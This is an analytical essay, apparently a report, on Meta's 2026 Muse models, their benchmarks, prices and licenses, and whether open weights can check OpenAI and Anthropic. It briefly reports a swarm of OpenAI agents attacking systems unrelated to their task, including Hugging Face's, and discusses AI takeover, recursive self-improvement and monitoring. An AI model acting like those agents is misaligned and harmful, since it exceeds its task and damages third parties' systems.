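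The change in subject matter explains much of Meta's lost ground without any gaming. Coding and science each count for a quarter of version 5, and coding had been a weak point for Meta since the first Muse Spark. Meta's models are stronger at office work. Muse Wonder Full scored highest of any model on GDP.pdf, a test of reading long professional documents, and Muse Wonder matched GPT-6 Astra on AutomationBench-AA, which tests work across business software. But those two tests together make up only a tenth of the index. Chinese open-weight models also fell further behind under version 5.

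The scores don't show which explanation is right. The answer hardly matters to a software company choosing a model, because the new tests resemble its work more closely than the old ones did. Someone who wants an assistant for documents and routine office tasks has better reason to consider Muse Wonder, and that use is closer to the market Meta said it wanted to serve.

Muse Wonder also lacked the price advantage of the Muse Spark models. At its highest setting it cost $6.95 per task on version 5 of the index, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra at $6.24, which scored 13 points higher. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task. A developer free to choose among these models would need a special reason to pay for Muse Wonder.

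### Muse Ember and the rest of 2026

Meta's next model, Muse Ember, was a small one introduced on November 9 for the repetitive jobs that software agents do, such as pulling facts out of documents or deciding which tool to call. It scored 36, the same as Claude Haiku 5.5, but cost $0.14 per task instead of $0.41, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). This independently supports the claim in Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) that no model scored higher for less money. Muse Ember's main weakness is knowledge. It declined to answer 64% of the questions on the factual test and got only 21% right.

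No newer Meta model had changed the company's position by early December, while its rivals continued to advance. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index by mid-November, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in Artificial Analysis' comparison.

This record supports a narrower version of the premise than Meta claimed in its announcements. Meta went from having no reasoning model to having one within a few points of the leaders, and its models improved with every release for six months. For a few weeks in the fall it was close to the lead on a respected independent test, but it never took the lead, and it was well behind OpenAI and Anthropic on the hardest coding and science tests available by the end of October. Wang had said in February that Meta's models would push the frontier before the end of the year, and one of them did so on office documents.

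### How much of the recovery reached the open models

All of Meta's scores in the table are for closed models, and a customer who depends on Muse Wonder is as exposed to Meta's decisions as a Claude customer is to Anthropic's.

The new team released its first open model, Muse Glimmer, in August. It did well for a model that runs on a laptop. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it scored 24% on a test of handling bank customers' requests, against 17% for a model of similar size from Alibaba's Qwen family. A model that small can replace a paid API for simple tasks, but it puts little pressure on companies selling the most capable models.

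Muse Spark Open, the large open model Meta released in October, scored 39 on the index, according to the Chinese news report *刚刚，美国最强开源模型发布！放中国只能排第七？* (智东西, 2026). Muse Wonder Full had 56 on the same version of the index at the time. Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is most likely Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, which would have lowered its score by about one point. If so, almost all of the 17-point gap comes from Meta's choice of which model to open. Meta had released two stronger generations, Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder, in the ten weeks between launching version 1.2 and publishing the open model's weights.

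Developers who download models gained from the rebuilding, since Muse Spark Open, which they got in October, was far more capable than Llama 4. The improvement is less clear relative to other downloadable models. In April 2025, Llama 4 Maverick was a close second to DeepSeek's model among those that answer without reasoning, while Muse Spark Open arrived behind several Chinese models that developers could already download.

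## What a counterweight to OpenAI and Anthropic would have to do

By October 2026 developers could download a large American model from Meta, though it was weaker than the models OpenAI and Anthropic sold. Wang's second premise is that a model like this would limit those two companies' power. Whether that is true depends on where their power over a customer comes from.

A counterweight works by narrowing the gap in value between closed models and the best downloadable one, so it can matter a great deal even with hardly any market share. Suppose a closed model is worth $100,000 a month to a software company, and the best downloadable model is worth $60,000 after running costs. The closed model's owner can charge up to $40,000 before the company would do better to switch. If a downloadable model worth $90,000 after running costs appears, that limit falls to $10,000. The company gains even if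 it never switches, and it would lose much less if the owner refused to sell to it.

### Rivals, counterweights and public goods

A rival can take market share without becoming a counterweight. If Meta sold only closed models and won a third of the market, customers would depend on three companies instead of two. Prices would probably fall, but all three could still turn away the same customers, retire old models and change their terms.

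The other extreme is a public good, such as a mathematical theorem, which anyone can use without using it up and nobody can keep from others. Released weights come close, except where the license restricts their use. New models don't, because whoever pays to train one can decide not to release it. Meta is therefore a counterweight only while it keeps releasing models, even though people can keep the old ones without its permission.

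A counterweight has to meet three conditions:

1. Customers can switch to it, which takes a usable license, hardware or a host to run the model, and software that doesn't depend on one supplier.
2. It is close enough in capability to be worth switching to, at least for the work those customers do.
3. Its owner can't easily withdraw it.

Meta's free chatbot does well on the first condition, since anyone with WhatsApp can try it. It fails the third because Meta can start charging, limit use, change how the chatbot behaves or close it in a particular country, and users have no copy to fall back on. *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg's August essay, promises free versions for billions of people and a private mode in which Meta can't see what users tell their AI, but Meta could still end the service.

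Released weights meet the third condition because Meta can't recall the copies, but they do become outdated. Zuckerberg writes in the essay that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months, and that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable". If so, a downloaded model loses much of its value as a counterweight within a year, and Meta has to meet the capability condition again with every generation.

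### Zuckerberg's argument for a balance of power

The essay is the fullest statement of the idea behind the April case, although it is Zuckerberg's and not Wang's. It is about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human ability. The argument has five steps:

1. People hold opposing values, and no technical method can make one AI serve all of them at once.
2. A single superintelligence would have to favor some values over others, so it could not be benevolent to everyone.
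3. People and institutions with competing interests check each other, as they do in democracies and markets.
4. If a few people, companies or governments hold superintelligence, or if an AI itself holds the power, those checks fail and everyone else does worse.
5. The remedy is to spread superintelligence to everyone, so that the balance of power favors individuals.

Zuckerberg says most laboratories other than Meta build AI for companies, governments and other institutions, so their success would tilt the balance towards institutions.

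The first two steps seem right. No AI could settle a dispute over abortion in a way that pleased everybody. But competing AIs wouldn't please everybody either, and someone who loses out when AIs compete may be no happier than someone overruled by a single AI. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third step. Zuckerberg appeals to the history of democracy and economics, where competition has worked best under laws and courts that no competitor controls. He assumes those institutions will keep working when the competitors have superintelligence, which needs a separate argument.

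In the fifth step, "spreading" could mean releasing weights or giving everyone a personal agent on Meta's servers, an AI that carries out tasks for its user. Zuckerberg spends far more of the essay on agents. He wants each agent to share its user's goals instead of the company's, within "important legal and safety boundaries", but Meta would set the safety boundaries and could change them for a billion agents overnight. He also says the balance would be better with several frontier laboratories whose models have different values. By that reasoning, releasing weights that outsiders can alter would improve the balance more than giving people free agents.

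### The superintelligent lawyer

Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, even when wrong on the merits. If everyone had one, he says, justice would be fairer than today, when one side often has more skill and money behind it.

Suppose a tenant sues a large landlord and both use the same model. If both models do the same amount of work, neither side has better legal help, and the facts and the law should decide the case. But the quality of a model's work depends partly on how much computing power it gets. A tenant who runs Muse Spark Open on the two desktop computers Meta described would get at most about 30 tokens a second, or 2.6 million a day. The landlord could prepare much better with the same weights by renting space in a data center and running a thousand copies. Some would read every document in the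 case, while others would draft hundreds of versions of each argument and test them against a copy playing the tenant's lawyer.

Zuckerberg relies on this effect elsewhere in the essay. When he discusses crime, he says defenders will have more computing power than criminals and so will get "significantly more intelligence from the same models." The same effect undermines his lawyer example, because a landlord with more computing power can get more from the same model than a tenant can. He also writes that computing power will always be finite. Meta plans to auction it to people who want more than the free version provides, and landlords can usually outbid tenants.

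Equal access to models would probably still make small cases fairer. A dispute over a deposit involves a few documents and one or two legal questions, so extra computing power would soon stop helping, and the tenant might otherwise have no lawyer. In a commercial suit with millions of documents, the richer side would keep much of its advantage.

Many of the other benefits Zuckerberg lists don't have this problem. A good tutor, for example, is useful regardless of what other people have. But the balance-of-power argument is about contests, where the value of what one side has depends on what the other side has, as with opposing lawyers. In these contests, equal access to models achieves little without a fairly equal share of computing power.

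Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, raises the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Zuckerberg writes that such a system could in theory get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. He wants Meta and other companies to build enough computing capacity to stay competitive at self-improvement while devoting the "significant majority" of that capacity to people's own goals.

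If self-improvement makes computing power a hundred times more effective, holding a significant majority of the world's computing power isn't enough to counterbalance a self-improving system. A system with 1% would match the other 99%, and one with 10% would have about eleven times as much effective power as everyone else combined. Zuckerberg says a balance could still exist if several laboratories achieved self-improvement at about the same time. It could also exist if the first laboratory to do so shared what its system had found, for example by releasing weights, but he doesn't propose that in this passage.

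### Whether attack is easier than defense

A second thought experiment considers superintelligent skill in cybersecurity instead of a lawyer. A single person with this skill could break into almost anything, but Zuckerberg expects that systems would become safer than they are now if everyone had it, because defenders would find and fix the flaws.

One objection is that an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to find them all, fix them and get everybody to install the fixes. Zuckerberg answers that widely used open-source software has proved more secure because more people examine it. He adds that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, relied on open models while repairing its systems after a security incident. He thinks AI will eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure.

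This is decent evidence that open models help defenders, but it doesn't show that they help defenders more than attackers. His own near-term plan suggests some doubt that they do. He wants labs to give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that it can repair critical systems before the public gets the final ones. That seems sensible, but it implies that releasing the same model to everyone on the same day might not be safe, and that defenders sometimes need a head start.

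Released weights are useful as a counterweight because they can't be withdrawn, but that will also make the mistake very hard to undo if Zuckerberg turns out to be wrong about attack and defense.

### Meta's own power

Meta is an odd candidate for limiting concentrated power. It already reaches billions of people and describes itself in its essay as "founder-controlled". Zuckerberg replies that the chief executives of all frontier labs have extensive authority over releases, and he promises Meta's board a say in the safety criteria, but at best this shows that Meta is no worse than the others.

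A better reply is that Zuckerberg no longer controls the weights once Meta releases them. Someone who distrusts him can run Muse Spark Open without relying on him to keep it available. That person still has good reason to hesitate over the free agent the essay offers, which would handle their health, money and relationships. So the objection is much stronger against the agent than against the open models, though Meta presents both as ways of putting power in people's hands.

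### Opening one model and keeping a better one

According to the essay, the most dangerous scenario is leading laboratories "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves". Yet ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reported that Meta opened only the small Muse Glimmer that day. When Meta opened a version of Muse Spark in October, it kept the stronger Muse Wonder closed.

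The most natural reading of Zuckerberg's warning is that it's about models outsiders can't use at all. Meta lets developers pay to use Muse Wonder, so it isn't quite being hypocritical. But on that reading, the warning doesn't apply to most of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell either.

The practical objection, which is harder to answer, is that an open model that trails the best closed ones does little to limit what their owners can charge for the most difficult work. It does limit what they can charge for work the open model does well, such as summarizing documents. Muse Spark Open also came out about ten weeks after Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2, longer than the two months Zuckerberg considers so valuable.

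Customers' freedom to leave also has little effect on what a laboratory does internally. If OpenAI or Anthropic used an unreleased model to build the next one, an open alternative might cost the laboratory some revenue, but it would still have the better model. Only an outside authority or a competitor that was nearly as advanced could check that power.

### Whether a counterweight would speed up the race

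Meta has to train stronger models as fast as the leaders do to stay close in capability. Each good open release then gives OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to release better models sooner. Zuckerberg doesn't seem to mind this acceleration. He writes that any policy delaying American releases, even by a month, could put American leadership at risk, though he concedes that more time may be safer when American labs are well ahead.

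Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledges a version of this problem at his own company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a leading laboratory can pull others towards safer practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top", but concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this pushes other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as safety. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks even Anthropic's safety practices are badly inadequate.

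The race was already close without Meta. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Another company slightly behind the leaders would probably neither speed up the race much nor do much to check them. To become a much better counterweight, Meta would also have to compete more seriously in the race.

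### The closed laboratories' case for restraint

Zuckerberg's essay criticizes people who think AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power is safe. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic don't describe their position that way. Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive named concentration of power and losing control of AI as those risks. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published on November 30, 2026, credits commercial competition with helping to "prevent a concentration of power". Altman and Brockman disagree with Zuckerberg over whether competition is enough.

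In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face's. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought that even an extra year or two to study models that are now capable enough to learn from could greatly reduce the danger.

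His proposals rely on supervision. He asked companies to give outside evaluators nearly as much access as employees have, democratic governments to help set common limits, and the United States to seek agreement with China. In the November essay he added an outline for legislation, which included a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a much more capable model to improve future ones. The legislation would also let the government block a company from releasing a model publicly or using it internally. But he called stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable".

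Anthropic has taken some of these steps alone. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It will also try a 14-day waiting period, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). These steps set the company back but may not give the world much more time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, and that a 60-to-90-day waiting period would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both are median estimates from a model with wide uncertainty.

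Altman and Brockman want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They suggest measuring ability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind, and say OpenAI's own pause in September hurt its competitive position.

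An outsider could suspect that all this protects the leaders. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. The suspicion is reasonable, since a leading company loses less when everyone slows down. But a limit on capability could also help a company that is catching up. If OpenAI and Anthropic had to stop at a certain level for a year, Meta could reach that level too, and an open model that capable would be a far better counterweight than any Meta has released.

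The safeguards are harder to apply to open models. Constantin reports that OpenAI would tie the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do. The owner of a closed model can monitor all of its users, but a developer that has released the weights cannot make the people running them monitor anything. A government with the power to block models would also have to act before the weights were released. Such rules might therefore allow closed models at a given level but forbid open ones, leaving customers without an alternative where they most wanted one.

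### Wang's post in November

Wang entered this argument on November 22, 2026, with a post on X titled "Superintelligence is Arriving". Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had just announced a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about the distribution of prime numbers. Wang wrote that models were clearly going to be intelligent enough "to automate all of AI research" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'Superintelligence is arriving'*). He saw specialized know-how, experiments and "plumbing" as the remaining obstacles.

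Giella (2026) reports in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that Wang found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" or over AI a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He accused the industry of lazy thinking for treating superintelligence as inevitable and asking only how to build it safely. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote. To avoid one, the whole industry would have to take "meaningfully different actions" from its "default path", according to Prokerala's *'Handover of society' to AI is risky as superintelligence is arriving* (2026).

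Part of this fits the April case. Wang wanted technology that gives all humans "greater agency and empowerment", which resembles both Axios' account of his views and Zuckerberg's essay. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) also presented the "handover" line as a rebuke to Anthropic. Unnamed sources said many employees there expected people to cede some decisions to superintelligent AI. A rebuke would continue the contrast from April, but Wang didn't name Anthropic in the line. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and said AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

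The proposed remedy has changed, though. The passages these outlets quoted don't mention open models, an American alternative or the power of OpenAI and Anthropic. The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026) describes a call for companies to put safety, security and alignment (making an AI's goals match what people intend) alongside technical progress. This call for the whole industry to change course is closer to what Amodei and Altman proposed a week later than to the idea of one company offsetting two others.

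When critics asked what Meta was doing about it, Wang cited Zuckerberg's call for laboratories to spend most of their computing power on serving people instead of on self-improvement, and Meta's decision to delay a Muse launch by months. If he meant the first Muse Spark, the New York Times had attributed that delay to weak test results. Both examples are about restraint, and neither involves releasing weights.

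Meta could combine openness with restraint by releasing models that people can safely control and withholding any that could build their own successors. But if Wang is right that models will soon be able to automate AI research, releasing the weights of such models would let anyone with enough computing power attempt the unconstrained self-improvement he warned about. Meta would therefore have to stop releasing weights at about the level where OpenAI and Anthropic stood to gain the most power from keeping their models closed.

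## Consumers, companies and governments: whether the labs really differ

Wang's first premise, according to Axios, is that OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly serve governments and companies, while Meta serves consumers. If so, ordinary people need another supplier, and Meta is an obvious candidate.

"Customers" can mean the people who use a product or the people who pay for it, and in AI these are often different groups. Meta looks most different from OpenAI and Anthropic when it is judged by who uses its products and they are judged by who pays. The difference is much less clear when all three are judged by the same measure.

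### OpenAI has both kinds of customer

OpenAI's large user base is hard to reconcile with Wang's premise that Meta's rivals have abandoned the public. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Emarketer, a market research firm, forecast that 36.6% of American internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, compared with 27.4% for Google's Gemini, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

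OpenAI's revenue fits the premise better. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that the company told investors revenue rose nearly 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion, as demand for its business products picked up. The enterprise business doubled that quarter, according to 21世纪经济报道's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026). On November 4 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that most revenue now came from enterprise sales, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI总裁称公司大部分收入来自企业销售，预计2027年做好上市准备* (2026), which adds that OpenAI had been trying harder to win business customers and compete with Anthropic, partly by promoting its Codex agent.

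These figures roughly suggest that OpenAI still earned most of its money from consumers in the spring, when Axios described Wang's view. If enterprise sales were a little over half of the third quarter's $10 billion, and twice those of the quarter before, they would have been about $2.5 billion of the second quarter's $6.7 billion. Consumer revenue would also have grown, from about $4.2 billion to nearly $5 billion. The estimate could be well off because it applies Brockman's November remark to the whole third quarter.

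Wang was reportedly describing a trend, though, and he was right about it. OpenAI trailed Anthropic among business customers in the first half of the year, then made up some ground after launching GPT-5.6 Sol and ChatGPT Work (吕, 2026, *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*). A company whose business sales double in three months has a strong reason to build its next products for businesses, and a reason to serve them first when computing power is short.

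Even so, OpenAI already gives a free assistant to a very large number of people, which is what Meta says it wants to do. OpenAI's consumer revenue of $5 billion a quarter is only about $4 per weekly user, so most of those users must be paying nothing.

### Anthropic fits the premise better

PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated in June that enterprises supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue and that more than 1,000 customers had contracts worth over $1 million a year. Emarketer forecast that only 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, about a seventh of ChatGPT's share. Its analyst Nate Elliott told MediaPost that Claude was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform".

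More recent figures come from the filing for Anthropic's planned stock market listing, but they divide customers by how much they spend. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that more than 11,900 customers each paid at least $100,000 in the year to September 30. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of the total, an average of about $2.2 million each. Some 40 million smaller customers paid the other 26%, or about $230 each.

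That 26% includes small firms as well as individuals, so it is not Anthropic's consumer share. Individuals also often use AI for their jobs, with more than 60% of American AI users saying they do, according to MediaPost. A freelance translator who pays for Claude could reasonably count as a consumer or a business.

Large organizations' spending also varies more than the averages suggest. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each person on Claude's enterprise plan who doesn't use it for coding. Even so, Anthropic depends on institutions by any of these measures. Wang's description fits Anthropic much better than it fits OpenAI, and the two businesses are less alike than the April contrast implied.

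### Who could use Meta AI, and who does

Meta's claim to reach more people than its rivals depends on apps people already have. Someone with WhatsApp can message the Meta AI assistant alongside friends and family, without installing anything or opening a new account. Meta also offers the assistant in Instagram and Facebook. Getting people to tap a button in these apps takes less persuasion than getting them to try a new service, as a rival must.

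*Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that an average of 3.64 billion people used Meta's apps every day in the third quarter of 2026. That number includes everyone who opened WhatsApp to answer a message or Instagram to look at pictures. It shows roughly how many people Meta could offer an assistant to, but doesn't measure how many want one.

In May 2025, Zuckerberg told shareholders that Meta AI had a billion monthly users. That was before any of the Muse models, so the number may have changed a lot. It would also be lower if Meta counted weekly users, as OpenAI does, because someone who asks Meta AI one question in a month is a monthly user but a weekly user in only one week out of four.

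Meta's apps had about three times as many daily users as OpenAI had weekly users, but Meta had no similar lead in people using an assistant. This is the weakest point in Meta's argument, because the reach of its apps makes Meta AI easy to try, but people can still prefer ChatGPT.

Consumers use Meta's apps, but most of its revenue comes from advertisers. It took in $64.6 billion in the third quarter, about $18 per daily user. The service is still just as useful to someone who can't afford a subscription, but Meta, too, has to please companies. How the three labs are grouped therefore depends on the test, since Meta would be on the institutional side if they were judged by who pays, and OpenAI would be beside Meta if they were judged by who uses the product.

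### The Muse app

Meta made its most direct attempt to win consumers on September 8, 2026, when it launched the Muse app in the United States. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) calls it the first personal AI agent "Built for Everyone", one that helps people with their goals and suggests ideas unprompted. The app is free to download, and people took it up quickly:

- **First two weeks:** Muse passed 2.5 million downloads and topped Apple's chart of free apps, according to Witman, who cites figures from the research firm Sensor Tower.
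- **October 1:** Downloads had passed 5 million, as Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*, reports.
- **After 40 days:** Sensor Tower estimated 10.2 million downloads in the United States alone. Only 11 other apps had passed 10 million that fast, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026).
- **October 21:** Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts.

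Download and account totals include people who tried the app once, so weekly use is more informative. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports internal data showing that, around the start of October, more than 3 million people a week gave Muse at least one instruction and more than 4 million used it in some way. The second figure is higher because agents can send someone a suggestion or a finished task without a new request. OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users are about 400 times the 3 million, but Muse was three weeks old and available in very few places, so the comparison mostly shows how early it was in its rollout.

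Sensor Tower's estimate that 30% of American users were still using the app after seven days is harder to interpret. The rest had stopped, at least for the moment, but many apps lose new users quickly, and an agent that manages someone's calendar or shopping requires more trust than a game.

According to EconoTimes, Meta devoted an estimated 39% of its own advertising spending to Muse in the first part of October, up from 23% in September, and the app rose from 73rd to 21st among American brands by number of ads seen. Meta wouldn't need to advertise this heavily if its three and a half billion daily users easily became users of a new AI product. The campaign also makes the early download figures a poor guide to what will happen after it ends.

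*Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's existing apps. That would be a lot for a free AI agent, though it may not be enough to repay Meta's spending. His expectation shows that Meta regards consumers as a source of profit, and not only as people to whom it owes access.

### What Meta sells to developers and companies

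While preparing Muse for consumers, Meta also entered its rivals' market. In July 2026 it opened the Meta Model API, which lets developers pay to use Muse Spark 1.1 on Meta's servers. According to Quartz (2026), this was the first time Meta had charged businesses for one of its AI models. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes Meta's shift from open alternative to low-cost closed competitor and notes that access was at first limited to a waiting list in the United States. Meta has since expanded access to more countries but still calls the service a preview.

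Meta charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Wang called this "very aggressive and attractive", and Zuckerberg put it at roughly a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for comparable models. A low price per token can exaggerate the saving, because one model may need more tokens than another to do the same job. Muse Spark 1.3 had the same token prices in September, and on Artificial Analysis' tests it was about 40% cheaper per task than GPT-5.6 Sol, well short of the roughly 75% saving that Zuckerberg's estimate implied.

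Developers can pay far less if they let Meta train on their data. Meta calls this the contributor tier and suggests it for prototypes and experiments. LiteLLM's *Day 0 support* lists the terms for Muse Spark 1.3:

| | Standard | Contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Input, per million tokens | $1.25 | $0.10 |
| Output, per million tokens | $4.25 | $0.20 |
| Repeated input that Meta has stored, per million tokens | $0.15 | $0.002 |
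| Requests allowed per minute | 3,000 | 100 |

A job with 10 million tokens of input and 2 million of output costs $21 at the standard price and $1.40 on the contributor tier. In return for the discount, Meta may use both the developer's prompts and the model's answers to train future models. Meta has long offered people cheap or free services and earned money from what it learns about them. A student building a first app might gladly accept these terms, but a hospital or a law firm couldn't send its clients' records under them, and a busy commercial service would soon reach the request limit.

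Muse Code, Meta's programming tool, competes with OpenAI's Codex for customers. LiteLLM describes Muse Spark 1.3 as tuned for coding and other long tasks, and reports Meta's internal finding that it used about 25% fewer tokens than version 1.2. Meta reserved Muse Wonder Full, its strongest model in October, for Muse Code subscribers and left it out of WhatsApp, which a company focused purely on consumers would not have done.

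In April, Meta's consumer focus could be read as a choice not to pursue business customers, but by October Meta was pursuing them, with a lower price as its main selling point. That doesn't mean developers have become its main concern. Its apps are far bigger than its API, which was only a few months old at the end of the year.

### Governments

Brockman's remark and PitchBook's estimate both group governments with other institutions, so individual agreements show more clearly which labs serve governments. In the summer of 2025, the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but not to Meta. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their assistants to federal agencies for $1.

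Meta also supplied governments, mainly by letting them use its model weights. In November 2024 it opened Llama to American defense and national security agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Scale AI, which Wang was still running, built a version called Defense Llama for military and intelligence work. In September 2025 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies, added Llama to its program for bringing AI into government. Agencies didn't have to negotiate a price because the models were free to download.

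These arrangements cover Llama, not Muse, and probably earned Meta little, but they make Wang an unlikely opponent of supplying AI to governments. The companies differ here in their terms. An agency that has downloaded Llama can keep using it even if its relationship with Meta breaks down, while one that subscribes to ChatGPT or Claude needs its supplier to keep providing access.

### Wide distribution and open weights reach different people

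The remaining difference is one of emphasis. Anthropic depends on institutional customers, and during 2026 OpenAI began to earn more from them than from consumers. Meta puts most of its effort into products for the public. But OpenAI also serves the public on an enormous scale, so Wang's premise doesn't show that people would lack advanced AI without Meta, but at most that they would have one fewer company to get it from.

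Wang's April case also combines free apps with open weights, although the two reach different people. An assistant in WhatsApp reaches people who will never download a model. Most people who can run a model as large as Muse Spark Open are at companies, universities, government agencies and hosting firms. Meta's open models therefore go first to the institutions that Wang reportedly associated with its rivals, while the consumers he wanted to serve get the closed models.

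Open weights can still help consumers indirectly. A small company could build a free assistant on Muse Spark Open for people who distrust both OpenAI and Meta, if the license allowed it and the company could pay for the computing. That assistant would widen people's choices more than another AI button in WhatsApp would, and it would compete with Meta AI, among other products.

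## How open the released models are

Meta released Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open under very different licenses. A small company could build a free assistant on Muse Glimmer without asking Meta for permission. If it used the much more capable Muse Spark Open, it would have to label its product and obey a list of banned uses, and it might need Meta's permission once it grew. The first half of the fourth premise, that Meta will release its models on usable terms, therefore has to be checked separately for each model.

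### What Meta's leaders said about openness

In July 2024, Zuckerberg published a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that Meta could afford to give Llama away because, unlike its closed rivals, it didn't make its money by selling access to models. Two years later, Meta opened a paid API, so that reason no longer applied.

Mark Zuckerberg was already more guarded about open source in July 2025, in a letter about "personal superintelligence". He still wanted to share the benefits widely, but wrote that superintelligence would bring new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On a call with investors the same day, he said Meta's thinking hadn't changed much, since it had always released some models and kept others. But he raised two concerns unrelated to safety: some models were becoming too big for most outsiders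 to run, and sharing them might mainly help Meta's competitors.

In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that Meta was working on a closed successor to Llama, which it could control and charge for. The hybrid plan Axios described in April 2026 was a compromise, and Meta gave no date for it.

The promise in August was much firmer because it named a model. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Zuckerberg also wrote that the United States should remove the obstacles facing American open models instead of trying to restrict foreign ones. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* gave a more commercial explanation for the change of position, which was that the cost of running AI had surged and large companies wanted control over their models.

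Three weeks later Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, and Constantin reported that the company hadn't decided whether to open that model, though the promise about version 1.2 still stood. According to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026), Wang said in October that Meta generally doesn't open its most capable models, for reasons that included safety and "capability boundaries". AiSeek condenses other outlets' coverage, so the phrase may not be Wang's own. It could mean that models above a certain level of capability are too dangerous to release, or that Meta wants to keep its lead.

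If Wang did say this, it is hard to reconcile with Meta's promise in August to open the most capable model it had. Meta kept to both positions only because it had released two stronger generations by the time it opened that model. Its practice in 2026 appears to be opening a leading model once a better one has replaced it. Developers could plan around such a rule, but Meta hasn't committed to it, and a company choosing a model in October couldn't know whether Muse Spark Open would ever have a successor.

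### What Meta did with each model

| Model | Released | Weights | License for the weights | Delay after the closed version | Meta's stated reason for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | April 5, 2025 | Open | Llama 4 Community License | None | Not withheld |
| Muse Spark | April 8, 2026 | Closed | None | Not opened | Said only that it hoped to open later versions |
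| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 5, 2026 | Opened October 15 as Muse Spark Open | Muse Model License | 71 days | Added safety training before release |
| Muse Glimmer | August 10, 2026 | Open | Apache 2.0 | None | Not withheld |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2, 2026 | Closed at launch | None | Undecided at launch | None reported |
| Muse Wonder | October 12, 2026 | Closed | None | Not opened | Safety and "capability boundaries", as reported |

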